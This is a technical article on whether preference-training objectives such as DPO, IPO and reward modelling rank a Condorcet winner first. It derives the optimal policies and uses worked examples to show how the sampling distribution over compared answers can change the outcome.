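# Whether preference-based alignment objectives respect the Condorcet winner when training samples are non-uniform

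## What is a Condorcet winner, and what would it mean for a trained model to respect it?

A Condorcet winner is an option that more than half of a group prefers to each other option in one-on-one comparisons. The term comes from the study of elections and honours the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French thinker who argued that such a candidate should win. It is relevant to language models because much of their training now uses comparisons. Someone picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then raises the probability of answers like the one they picked. Two common methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), train the model directly on those choices, without first building a separate network, called a reward model, to score answers.

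If one of the possible answers to a prompt is a Condorcet winner, it seems natural to expect a model trained on people's comparisons to favour it. Whether the model does is a mathematical question that first requires some definitions.

### From comparisons to a table

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the main reason for using comparisons is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a single prompt. Engineers draw a few answers from a reference model, typically one that has already learned from example answers, and ask people to label either one pair or all the pairs. Three answers make three pairs, but ten make 45, and a human label costs far more than another generated answer.

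The labels come from paid annotators and sometimes from ordinary users. ChatGPT, for instance, occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) treats this feature as a data source. Some teams use an AI model as the judge, in which case "people" below should read "the judge's verdicts". Annotators may also rate their preference on a finer scale. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but the reward model still received only a binary signal. Binary labels don't record how strongly each person felt, though when many people judge the same pair, the labels still give the share who preferred each answer.

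Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define that share as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one answer to the other. The shares for all pairs form the preference matrix P, where P_ij is the share of annotators who prefer answer i to answer j. An annotator who sees no difference counts half for each side, so P_ij + P_ji = 1. By convention, P_ii = 1/2.

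Nobody observes this matrix exactly. MultiPref, a public dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), is well annotated by the standards of the field. It has 10,461 pairs of answers over 5,323 prompts, with four annotators for each pair, two of whom hold a graduate degree in the relevant subject. But four votes can only show a share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and about a quarter of the annotations are ties. Two pairs per prompt is also too few to show much about how three or four answers compare. Theorists usually assume that P is known. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) does so explicitly, so that any failure in its analysis comes from the training objective and not from a shortage of labels.

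### Five annotators and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them rank Red first, then Green, then Blue. The other three rank Blue first, then Red, then Green. If the colours are three possible answers to a prompt and the people are annotators, counting their preferences gives the preference matrix, in which each entry is the share of annotators who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

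| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Green** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Blue** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Blue beats Red by three votes to two and beats Green by the same margin, so Blue is the Condorcet winner. In symbols, answer c is a Condorcet winner if P_cj > 1/2 for every other answer j. There can be at most one, because two winners would each have to beat the other.

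Blue wins only narrowly, though. Red beats Green five to nil, nobody ranks Red last, and two people in five rank Blue last. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda thought that margins like these should count, and the question is still not fully settled. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five rankings, with numbered responses in place of colours. These rankings are a convenient test case because the majority's favourite is not the answer with the broadest support.

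### When there is no winner

Some groups have no Condorcet winner. Suppose there are three annotators instead of five, with the rankings Red, Green, Blue; Green, Blue, Red; and Blue, Red, Green. Two of the three prefer Red to Green, two prefer Green to Blue, and two prefer Blue to Red, so every answer loses to another by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it arises even though each person's ranking is consistent. Chen and colleagues write the general version with a margin a between 0 and 1/2, so that each answer beats the next in the cycle with share 1/2 + a. In this example, a = 1/6.

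A Condorcet winner can exist even when other answers form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers. The first beats the second with 51 percent, the second beats the third with 51 percent, and the third beats the first with 54 percent. The fourth is the Condorcet winner because it beats the other three, with 53, 52 and 51 percent.

The converse does hold if there are no exact ties, so a set of answers with no winner must contain a cycle. Since every answer is beaten by some other answer, we can start anywhere and keep moving to an answer that beats the current one. With finitely many answers, we must eventually return to one we have already visited, and the steps between the two visits form a cycle.

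For cases like these, voting theorists use a generalisation called the Smith set, after John H. Smith, who wrote *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973). It is the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group by majority. If a Condorcet winner exists, the Smith set contains only that answer. In the three-way cycle above it contains all three colours, and adding Beige, which everyone dislikes, would not change it. There is always exactly one such smallest group. If two groups each beat everything outside themselves and neither contained the other, an answer found only in the first and an answer found only in the second would each have to beat the other, which is impossible.

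### Why a test for elections applies to training

Voting theorists judge a voting rule partly by whether it is Condorcet consistent, meaning that it always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls this "one natural requirement" and gives an example in which a familiar rule fails it. Twenty-one voters choose among three candidates, and A gets 8 first places, B gets 7 and C gets 6. If the candidate with the most first places wins, A is elected. But 13 of the 21 voters prefer B to A, 13 prefer C to A, and 13 prefer C to B. C finishes last even though it is the Condorcet winner, since a majority prefers it to each of the others. Not every theorist accepts the requirement, and whether a language model should meet it is a separate question from whether it does.

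Training on comparisons resembles a voting rule closely enough for the same test to make sense. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make the link formal. A trained model's probabilities for its possible answers depend on the preferences of the people who supplied the comparisons, and voting theory calls a function from people's preferences to a probability distribution over options a probabilistic social choice function. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly describes DPO as selecting a policy that does well in a tournament among answers, with each comparison as one match. If annotators disagree and the model ends up favouring one answer, something in the training procedure has settled the disagreement, even if the engineers did not think of it as an election.

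The analogy between elections and preference training has limits, which Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks all of them. In preference training, the possible answers are practically endless, each annotator sees only a few, and nothing guarantees which annotator sees which pair. With complete ballots, nobody has to decide how often each candidate is compared, but in training that frequency always has to be set, whether deliberately or by accident.

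The sampling distribution, μ, gives the probability μ_i of drawing answer i as one side of a comparison. Under independent sampling, which Chen and colleagues assume, both sides are drawn separately from μ, so the pair (i, j) appears with probability μ_i μ_j. If μ is uniform over the three colours, the three pairs come up equally often. Now suppose the sampler draws Red 50 percent of the time, Blue 40 percent and Green 10 percent. The chance of a Red–Blue comparison, in either order, is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40. For Red–Green it is 0.10 and for Blue–Green 0.08. The remaining 0.42 goes to pairs of identical answers, which carry no information, so about 69 percent of the useful comparisons are now between Red and Blue. The five annotators' preferences have not changed, and neither has P.

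Uniform sampling would be unlikely in practice. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's probability tends to concentrate around a few kinds of answer, and that one substantive answer can appear in many paraphrases. Lambert adds that practitioners prefer to compare answers from the model they are training or a close relative of it (on-policy data), so the model's existing habits shape the sample. The pair frequencies also need not come from independent draws from any μ. Han and colleagues propose generating a large pool of answers and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs. If someone compared Red with Blue and Blue with Green, but never Red with Green, independent sampling could not produce the resulting pair weights. A zero weight for Red–Green requires μ to be zero for Red or Green, which would also remove one of the other pairs.

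### What "respect" could mean

An election produces a winner, whereas a language model has a policy, π, which is the probability it gives each answer to the prompt. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, and the objective rewards agreement with the comparisons while penalising movement away from π_ref. A number β sets the balance. Chen and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues define β so that a larger value pushes the policy harder towards preferred answers and further from the reference. Han and colleagues, like some other writers on DPO, attach β to the penalty, so a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference.

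A trained model usually gives every answer some probability, so "the model picks the Condorcet winner" is ambiguous. Suppose the reference model gives Red a high probability, and training on the five annotators' preferences has the following effect. The numbers are invented to illustrate the ambiguity and do not come from any objective.

| | Reference policy | Trained policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
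| **Red** | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| **Green** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| **Blue** | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.50 |

Blue's probability has risen to 2.5 times its reference value, while the others have fallen. Red is still the most probable answer, and the model is far from giving only Blue. It is reasonable to require that the Condorcet winner gain the most relative to the reference, that it become the most probable answer, or that it become the only answer, and different authors use different criteria.

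The best measure of what the comparisons did is which answer gained the most probability, although this looks like the weakest of the criteria. The Condorcet winner may be a model's most probable answer simply because the reference model already gave it a high probability. If Blue had started at 0.80 and fallen to 0.70 while Red climbed from 0.15 to 0.27, Blue would still be the most probable answer even though training had lowered its probability. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing a uniform reference policy, under which the answer that gains the most is also the most probable. Their criterion, Condorcet-top, requires the winner to get strictly more probability than every other answer. They note that the results carry over to any reference policy if π_i is replaced by the change, log(π_i / π_ref,i).

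Requiring the Condorcet winner to be the only answer is much stronger than the other two requirements and implies both. Maura-Rivero and colleagues apply this standard when they recommend a voting rule that gives a Condorcet winner probability one, and Liu and colleagues study the limit in which the penalty for leaving the reference policy shrinks to zero. With any positive penalty, the trained policy usually keeps some probability on every answer the reference policy could give, so the penalty itself usually prevents the policy from meeting the requirement exactly. Dai and Fleisig study reward models, so they restate Condorcet consistency as a condition on scores. Their version averages the strength of individual preferences, so a minority with strong preferences could outweigh a majority with weak ones, whereas Condorcet's criterion counts only how many people prefer each answer.

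A training objective respects the Condorcet winner if it ranks that answer top. Unless otherwise specified, the top-ranked answer is the one that gains the most relative to the reference policy, as measured by π_i / π_ref,i.

Suppose a preference matrix has a Condorcet winner, as the one for the three colours does, and DPO or IPO is trained to its optimum on samples drawn from a distribution μ. The question is whether the trained model ranks the Condorcet winner top. The answer might be yes for every μ or only for some, and it might also depend on the matrix. Dependence on the matrix would be awkward in practice, because whoever draws the samples has to do so before seeing the labels.

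## How does a preference objective turn comparisons into a policy?

We can find which answer a trained model ranks top by finding the policy that minimises the loss, since that is where training would end. For IPO, a formula gives this policy, and for DPO, an equation determines its ranking of the answers. Both results assume that labels are unlimited, so P is exact, that the sampler draws the two answers in a pair independently from μ, with every answer having a nonzero probability, and that the model can set the probability of each answer freely.

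The last assumption is the least realistic, because a network uses the same parameters for every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that a reward model limited to linear functions of fixed features can give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers. The derivations below ignore such limits to show how the objectives themselves handle disagreement.

Each answer's gain on a log scale is g_i = log(π_i / π_ref,i), and the answer with the largest g_i ranks first.

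### The weighted win rate

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced IPO with a simple aim. The model should give answers that people prefer to answers drawn from μ, without straying far from the reference policy. IPO therefore looks for the policy that maximises

Σ_i π_i (Pμ)_i − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_i π_i log(π_i / π_ref,i), is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The weighted win rate, (Pμ)_i = Σ_j μ_j P_ij, is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers answer i to an answer drawn from μ.

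With uniform sampling over the three colours, Red's weighted win rate is (0.5 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.633. Blue's is 0.567 and Green's is 0.300, so Blue is second even though it is the Condorcet winner. The skewed sampler from the previous section draws Red 50 percent of the time, Green 10 percent and Blue 40 percent. With that sampler, Red's win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.51, Green's is 0.21 and Blue's is 0.56, which puts Blue first.

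Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a principled case for judging a model this way. In *Preference learning made easy*, they prove that the only evaluations that respect both people's preferences and how often each answer occurs are win rates against some comparison distribution, possibly with an increasing function applied to the individual preference shares. But somebody has to choose the comparison distribution, and P provides no basis for the choice.

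The policy that maximises IPO's objective follows from a short argument that works for any fixed scores s_i, not only win rates. Define a policy ρ by

ρ_i = π_ref,i · exp(β s_i) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then log ρ_i = log π_ref,i + β s_i − log Z, and substituting this into KL(π ‖ ρ) gives

KL(π ‖ ρ) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β Σ_i π_i s_i + log Z.

Dividing by β and rearranging,

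Σ_i π_i s_i − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ ρ).

The left side is the quantity to maximise. On the right, Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = ρ. So ρ is the one best policy. With s_i = (Pμ)_i, this gives the IPO policy:

π_i ∝ π_ref,i · exp(β (Pμ)_i).

The log-gain of each answer is β times its weighted win rate, plus a constant that is the same for all answers.

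### The same policy from labelled pairs

An engineer does not have the weighted win rates, only a pile of labelled pairs. Azar and colleagues point out that one could estimate the win rates and use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, but both steps are costly. They derived a loss that needs only the pairs. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, it is

Σ_i Σ_j μ_i μ_j P_ij (g_i − g_j − β/2)².

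This loss pulls the difference g_i − g_j towards β/2 each time an annotator prefers i to j, and towards −β/2 each time an annotator prefers j to i. The average target for the pair is β(P_ij − 1/2), which is close to zero when annotators are almost evenly split and larger in magnitude when most of them agree.

To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to one log-gain, g_k. It appears in the terms where k is the preferred answer and in those where it is the rejected one, and together these give

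2μ_k Σ_j μ_j [P_kj (g_k − g_j − β/2) + P_jk (g_k − g_j + β/2)].

Since P_kj + P_jk = 1, the square bracket simplifies to g_k − g_j − β(P_kj − 1/2). Setting the whole expression to zero and dividing by 2μ_k leaves

g_k = β (Pμ)_k + Σ_j μ_j g_j − β/2.

The last two terms are the same for every k, so they shift all the log-gains equally, and the size of the shift is fixed because probabilities must add up to 1. This gives the policy found above. It is a minimum because the loss is a sum of squares with positive weights, and the loss stays constant only if every g changes by the same amount. Chen and colleagues prove the same result in matrix form in their Proposition 1.

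Because the answers in each pair are sampled independently, dividing by μ_k leaves every answer compared against the same mixture of opponents, with weights μ_j. If the pair weights came from another scheme, each answer could have a different mixture, and the formula would then fail.

In the colour example, this loss ranks Red above Blue, the Condorcet winner, under uniform sampling. The average targets, as multiples of β, are 0.5 for Red over Green, 0.1 for Blue over Red and 0.1 for Blue over Green. No set of log-gains can meet all three, because putting Blue 0.1 above both of the others would make Red and Green equal. With three answers and equal weights, the least-squares difference for a pair is two-thirds of its own target plus one-third of the difference implied by going through the remaining answer. For Red over Blue, the pair's own target is −0.1 and the route through Green gives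 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The fitted difference is (2/3)(−0.1) + (1/3)(0.4) = 0.067, so Red ranks above Blue. Three of the five annotators prefer Blue to Red, but the unanimous preference for Red over Green outweighs that majority.

### DPO and reward models

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a score r_i, and the share of people who prefer i to j is σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function. Odds therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, if 60 percent prefer A to B and 70 percent prefer B to C, then about 78 percent must prefer A to C.

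The five annotators' preferences do not fit this model. Red beats Blue with odds of 2 to 3, and Blue beats Green with odds of 3 to 2. The product is 1, so Bradley–Terry predicts an even split between Red and Green, but all five annotators prefer Red.

Engineers fit the scores anyway. The traditional route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. A reward model learns scores that minimise

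−Σ_i Σ_j μ_i μ_j P_ij log σ(r_i − r_j),

and then the policy is trained to earn a high reward, with the same KL penalty as before. By the argument in the previous section, the best policy at the second stage is π_i ∝ π_ref,i · exp(β r_i). DPO merges the stages. It replaces r_i in the loss with g_i/β and minimises over policies directly. Every policy corresponds to a set of scores and every set of scores to a policy, apart from a constant added to all the scores, so the two routes have the same optimum. Azar and colleagues prove that this holds whether or not the preferences fit Bradley–Terry, provided that the loss has a finite minimum.

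For the minimum itself, write θ_i for the scores g_i/β and differentiate with respect to θ_k. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so the result is

μ_k Σ_j μ_j [−P_kj (1 − σ(θ_k − θ_j)) + P_jk σ(θ_k − θ_j)].

Replace P_jk with 1 − P_kj and the bracket reduces to σ(θ_k − θ_j) − P_kj. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimality condition

Σ_j μ_j σ(θ_k − θ_j) = (Pμ)_k for every answer k.

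The right side is again the weighted win rate, and the left side is the win rate that the fitted scores imply. So DPO reproduces each answer's overall win rate exactly, but not necessarily the result of any single pair. For the colours under uniform sampling, the solution is θ = 1.55 for Red, 1.24 for Blue and 0 for Green. These scores imply that Red beats Blue with a share of 0.58, when the true share is 0.40, and beats Green with a share of 0.82, when the true share is 1. The two errors cancel because the implied shares and the true shares both sum to 1.4.

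The ranking now follows without solving for the scores. Let f(t) = Σ_j μ_j σ(t − θ_j). This function is the same for every answer, and it increases with t because σ does. The optimality condition gives f(θ_k) = (Pμ)_k, so an answer with a higher weighted win rate gets a higher score.

| | Win rate, uniform μ | DPO score, uniform μ | Win rate, skewed μ | DPO score, skewed μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
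| **Red** | 0.633 | 1.55 | 0.51 | 1.44 |
| **Green** | 0.300 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| **Blue** | 0.567 | 1.24 | 0.56 | 1.65 |

IPO, DPO and reward modelling followed by KL-regularised optimisation therefore rank the answers identically when they use the same μ, so either all of them rank the Condorcet winner first or none does. The scores generally depend on μ, except when P fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

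One published example seems to contradict this. Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a matrix of four answers in which the fourth beats each of the others with probability 0.75 and the first beats the second with probability 0.99. At one setting of the penalty, IPO chose the fourth answer and DPO chose the first. The reference policy was uniform, and under uniform sampling the weighted win rates are 0.69 for the fourth answer and 0.50 for the first, so DPO's true optimum must also favour the fourth. The difference has to come from something the derivation leaves out, such as unequal numbers of comparisons, sampling noise or training that had not converged.

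### An old result about tournaments

Under uniform sampling, ranking by win rate is the Borda count, in which each voter gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it. Red gets two points from each of the first two annotators and one from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Blue gets 6 and Green gets 2. Dividing these totals by the five annotators gives 1.4, 1.2 and 0.4, which are the row sums of P without the diagonal. Under non-uniform sampling, the rule becomes a weighted Borda count, in which beating a frequently sampled answer counts more than beating a rarely sampled one.

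Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model, in which case the condition just describes a good fit. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues stated the connection to Borda in roughly its modern form, without that assumption.

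Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to language models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. In their example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot are well-off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that a reward model trained on uniformly sampled pairs combines such conflicting preferences by Borda count.

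The proof also covers a common penalty on large scores, (λ/2) Σ_k θ_k², which adds λθ_k to the derivative with respect to θ_k. Under uniform sampling, the ranking still follows the win rates because the left side of the optimality condition is the same increasing function for every answer. Under non-uniform sampling, dividing by μ_k turns the extra term into λθ_k/μ_k, which differs from answer to answer. The penalty then holds the scores of rarely sampled answers closer to zero, and the ranking can depart from the weighted win rates. Weighting each answer's penalty by μ_k would remove this problem.

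### Same order, different gaps

The objectives give the same order, but the gaps between the probabilities can differ considerably. With uniform sampling, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, IPO gives Red a probability of 0.38, Blue 0.35 and Green 0.27, while DPO gives them 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11.

When there are only two answers and a share p of people prefer the better one, the answers' weighted win rates differ by p − 1/2 and their DPO scores differ by log(p/(1 − p)).

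| Share preferring the better answer | IPO gap (multiple of β) | DPO gap (multiple of β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | infinite |

When votes are close, DPO's gaps are about four times IPO's, because σ(x) is roughly 1/2 + x/4 for small x. Substituting this into the optimality condition gives θ_k ≈ 4(Pμ)_k plus a constant, so DPO at a given β behaves much like IPO at 4β. The factor is about 4.6 for the colours under uniform sampling.

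The infinite gap in the last row was the main reason for inventing IPO. If everyone prefers one of two answers, DPO's optimum gives the other a probability of zero, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference policy. IPO with a uniform reference gives the better answer a probability of σ(β/2), which is 0.62 at β = 1. With more answers, no finite scores minimise the DPO loss if the answers split into two groups and everyone prefers every member of one to every member of the other, because raising all the scores in the favoured group always lowers the loss. The colours have no such split, because although all five annotators prefer Red to Green, some prefer Green to Blue and some prefer Blue to Red.

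When only a few annotators judge each pair, they often all agree even if the wider population doesn't. If 80 percent of annotators prefer one answer, four annotators chosen at random will all prefer it 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Azar and colleagues tested the effect of unanimous labels by training on three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. DPO learned to give only a at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. They suggest that the two-stage method is less affected in practice because engineers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite scores that would fit the labels best.

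Training may also stop well short of the optimum, and then the equivalence gives no guarantee. Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss during training does not always mean a higher win rate.

### What the reference policy changes

The IPO formula also shows how large β must be before the answer that gains the most becomes the most probable. Answer i ends up more probable than answer j exactly when

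β [(Pμ)_i − (Pμ)_j] > log(π_ref,j / π_ref,i).

For DPO, θ_i − θ_j replaces the difference in win rates. The left side is how strongly the comparisons favor i over j, and the right side is how strongly the reference policy favored j over i.

The reference policy from the previous section gave Red 0.60 and Blue 0.10, so Red starts with a log-probability advantage of log 6 ≈ 1.79. Under the skewed sampler, Blue has the highest weighted win rate, but it leads Red by only 0.05. Blue therefore overtakes Red under IPO only when β is above 1.79/0.05, or about 36.

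| | Reference | IPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| **Green** | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| **Blue** | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.55 |

At β = 10, Blue's probability has more than doubled and Red's has grown by a factor of only 1.3, but Red is still far ahead. DPO's larger gaps lower the crossover to a β of about 8.6.

Even if every vote favours the same answer, the trained model may still give another answer a higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the condition for a single labelled pair. When the IPO loss on the pair reaches zero, the log of the ratio between the preferred and rejected answers' probabilities is exactly β/2 higher than under the reference policy. If the reference policy favoured the rejected answer by a factor of more than e^(β/2), the trained model still gives that answer the higher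 probability. With the 6-to-1 ratio above, this happens for any β below about 3.6.

For a given μ, β and π_ref do not change how a single round of training ranks the answers by gain, because neither appears in the weighted win rates or the DPO optimality condition. The reference policy can still affect the ranking if engineers also use it as the sampler. With the reference policy above, μ would be 0.60 for Red, 0.30 for Green and 0.10 for Blue. The weighted win rates would then be 0.64, 0.19 and 0.59, so Red would gain the most.

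## Is the Condorcet winner ranked top when the sampling distribution is fixed?

That depends on the distribution, and even uniform sampling fails to rank the Condorcet winner top for the five annotators. The weighted win rates were 0.633 for Red, 0.300 for Green and 0.567 for Blue. With a uniform reference policy and β = 3, the exponentials in the IPO formula are 6.69, 2.46 and 5.47, which give Red a probability of 46 percent, Green 17 percent and Blue 37 percent. Blue, the Condorcet winner, ranks second.

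Increasing β, which pushes harder towards preferred answers, makes this worse. At β = 30, Red has 88 percent and Blue 12 percent, because β multiplies a lead that Red already has. DPO at β = 3 gives Red 71 percent and Blue 28 percent. More labels would not help, since the calculation already uses the exact preference shares.

### A test for any sampler

Both objectives order the answers by weighted win rate, so we can compare the Condorcet winner c with a rival j by subtracting one win rate from the other:

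(Pμ)_c − (Pμ)_j = Σ_k μ_k (P_ck − P_jk).

Two terms of this sum involve the direct contest between c and j. The term for k = c is μ_c (1/2 − P_jc), which equals μ_c (P_cj − 1/2) because P_jc = 1 − P_cj. The term for k = j is μ_j (P_cj − 1/2). Moving the remaining terms to the other side shows that c ranks above j exactly when

(μ_c + μ_j)(P_cj − 1/2) > Σ_k μ_k (P_jk − P_ck),

where the sum runs over every answer k other than c and j.

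The left side is the size of the majority that prefers c to j, multiplied by how often the sampler draws one of those two answers. The right side measures how much better j does than c against the other answers, with each weighted by how often it appears. To be the Condorcet winner, c needs only a majority over each rival. The training objectives also count performance against third answers, where a large enough advantage for j can outweigh c's majority over it. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), a paper on algorithms that learn from repeated comparisons, describes the typical case, in which the Condorcet winner beats every other answer narrowly, while a rival loses narrowly to it and beats all the others by a wide margin.

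Red is that kind of rival to Blue. Blue's majority over Red is 0.1 above one half. Against Green, Red scores 1 and Blue scores 0.6, a difference of 0.4. Blue therefore ranks above Red when

0.1 (μ_Red + μ_Blue) > 0.4 μ_Green.

The three shares add up to 1, so this becomes 0.1 (1 − μ_Green) > 0.4 μ_Green, or μ_Green < 0.2. Blue always ranks above Green, because Green loses to Red unanimously and so does worse against Red than Blue does. Blue is therefore top exactly when the sampler draws Green less than 20 percent of the time. The table shows IPO's policy at β = 3 with a uniform reference and the remaining draws split equally between Red and Blue.

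| Share of draws that are Green | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 17% | 45% |
| 20% | 42% | 17% | 42% |
| 33% (uniform) | 46% | 17% | 37% |
| 60% | 54% | 16% | 30% |

Green's probability barely moves, but the balance between Red's and Blue's probabilities changes. When Green makes up 60 percent of the draws, Blue ends with less than the one-third probability it started with. The ratio of Red to Blue in the sample has no effect on which of them ranks higher. The skewed sampler from the earlier examples favours Red but still puts Blue first because it draws Green only 10 percent of the time.

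Maura-Rivero and colleagues use these annotators to show that reinforcement learning from human feedback violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on a third. When Red and Blue are the only options, Blue wins because the majority prefers it. Adding Green puts Red first, even though nobody's opinion of Red or Blue has changed. These two cases correspond to Green shares of 0 and one-third. According to the test, the order changes at a share of one-fifth, so Blue still ranks first when Green is sampled less often than that.

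A third answer can overturn the majority only if the two leading answers beat it at different rates. Suppose everyone ranks Beige last. Then P_jk and P_ck are both 1 when k is Beige, so Beige adds nothing to the right side however often the sampler draws it. It shrinks the gap between Red's and Blue's win rates but cannot reverse their order. Green, however, lowers Blue's win rate relative to Red's, because two annotators rank Blue below Green and none ranks Red below it.

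Uniform sampling is sometimes the safer choice. Take the four-answer example from Liu and colleagues, in which the first three answers form a cycle and the fourth beats them with 53, 52 and 51 percent. Under uniform sampling the fourth answer has the highest win rate, 0.515, and the third comes next with 0.505. The third answer does slightly better than the fourth against the first, by 54 percent to 53, and worse against the second, by 49 percent to 52. Putting these numbers into the test shows that the third answer overtakes the Condorcet winner when

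0.01 μ_1 − 0.03 μ_2 > 0.01 (μ_3 + μ_4),

which simplifies to μ_1 > 1/2 + μ_2. If the sampler draws the first answer 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, the third answer has a win rate of 0.526 and the Condorcet winner 0.524.

### How large a majority is safe

The test also shows how strong a Condorcet winner must be before its rank is secure under a given sampler. Suppose c beats every other answer with a share of at least 1/2 + m, and let t be the share of draws that go to answers other than c and j. The left side of the test is then at least (1 − t)m. On the right, P_jk cannot exceed 1 and P_ck is at least 1/2 + m, so the whole sum is at most t(1/2 − m). The winner is sure to rank above j if

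(1 − t)m > t(1/2 − m), which simplifies to m > t/2.

This bound is the best possible without further information about P. If c beats every other answer by exactly m and j unanimously beats every answer other than c and j, both estimates are exact, and any m below t/2 puts j ahead. The colour example is such a case, with m = 0.1 and t equal to Green's share, so the order changes at exactly 20 percent.

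When K answers are equally likely, t is 1 − 2/K, and the winner needs a share above 1 − 1/K against every rival to be certain of first place. That threshold is 67 percent with three answers, so Blue's 60 percent falls short. It rises to 75 percent with four answers and 90 percent with ten. These are worst cases, and a winner with a smaller majority will often still rank top. But the direct contest between any two answers gets less weight as the number of answers grows. With 20 equally likely answers, each draw has only a 10 percent chance of being c or j. Even if 60 percent of people prefer c to j, j ranks above c if it does just over 1.1 percentage points better than c, on average, against the other 18.

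### No fixed sampler works for every group

A sampler that draws Green 10 percent of the time gives the right result for the five annotators, but Chen and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4 that no single distribution works for every group of people. Given any μ with a positive probability for every answer, they construct a preference matrix whose Condorcet winner does not rank top.

For three answers, set

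P_12 = P_13 = 1/2 + μ_3/4 and P_23 = 1/2 + (2μ_1 + 2μ_2 + μ_3)/4.

Because the probabilities add up to 1, P_23 equals 1 − μ_3/4, so all the entries are valid shares. Answer 1 beats both others and is the Condorcet winner. Now compare it with answer 2. The left side of the test is (μ_1 + μ_2)μ_3/4. On the right, P_23 − P_13 = (1 − μ_3)/2 = (μ_1 + μ_2)/2, so the right side is μ_3(μ_1 + μ_2)/2, twice as large. Answer 2 therefore beats the Condorcet winner's win rate by

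μ_3(μ_1 + μ_2)/4,

which is positive for every such μ. The construction gives the winner a majority that shrinks with μ_3, so however rarely the sampler draws answer 3, the winner's lead over answer 2 is too thin to survive it.

A Condorcet winner is the only member of the Smith set, and in a transitive matrix it also comes first in the order. The same matrix therefore shows that no fixed μ always ranks the Smith set above the other answers or always preserves a transitive order.

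The proof extends to more than three answers. Let m be the combined probability of every answer except 1 and 2, which replaces μ_3 in the formulas. Each of these other answers has the same shares against 1 and 2 as answer 3 had, and they tie with one another. Their terms in the test then add up to the single term for answer 3, and answer 2 wins by m(1 − m)/4.

To see the effect on a particular sampler, take the one in the table that draws Red and Blue 45 percent of the time each and Green 10 percent. The construction with Blue as answer 1 and Red as answer 2 gives Blue 52.5 percent against each rival and Red 97.5 percent against Green. Forty annotators can produce exactly these shares:

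| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20 | Blue, Red, Green |
| 1 | Blue, Green, Red |
| 19 | Red, Green, Blue |

Blue beats both Red and Green by 21 votes to 19, so it is the Condorcet winner, and more than half of the annotators rank it first. But Red's weighted win rate is 0.536 and Blue's is 0.514. Red therefore ranks first for these forty annotators, although Blue ranked first for five annotators with the same sampler.

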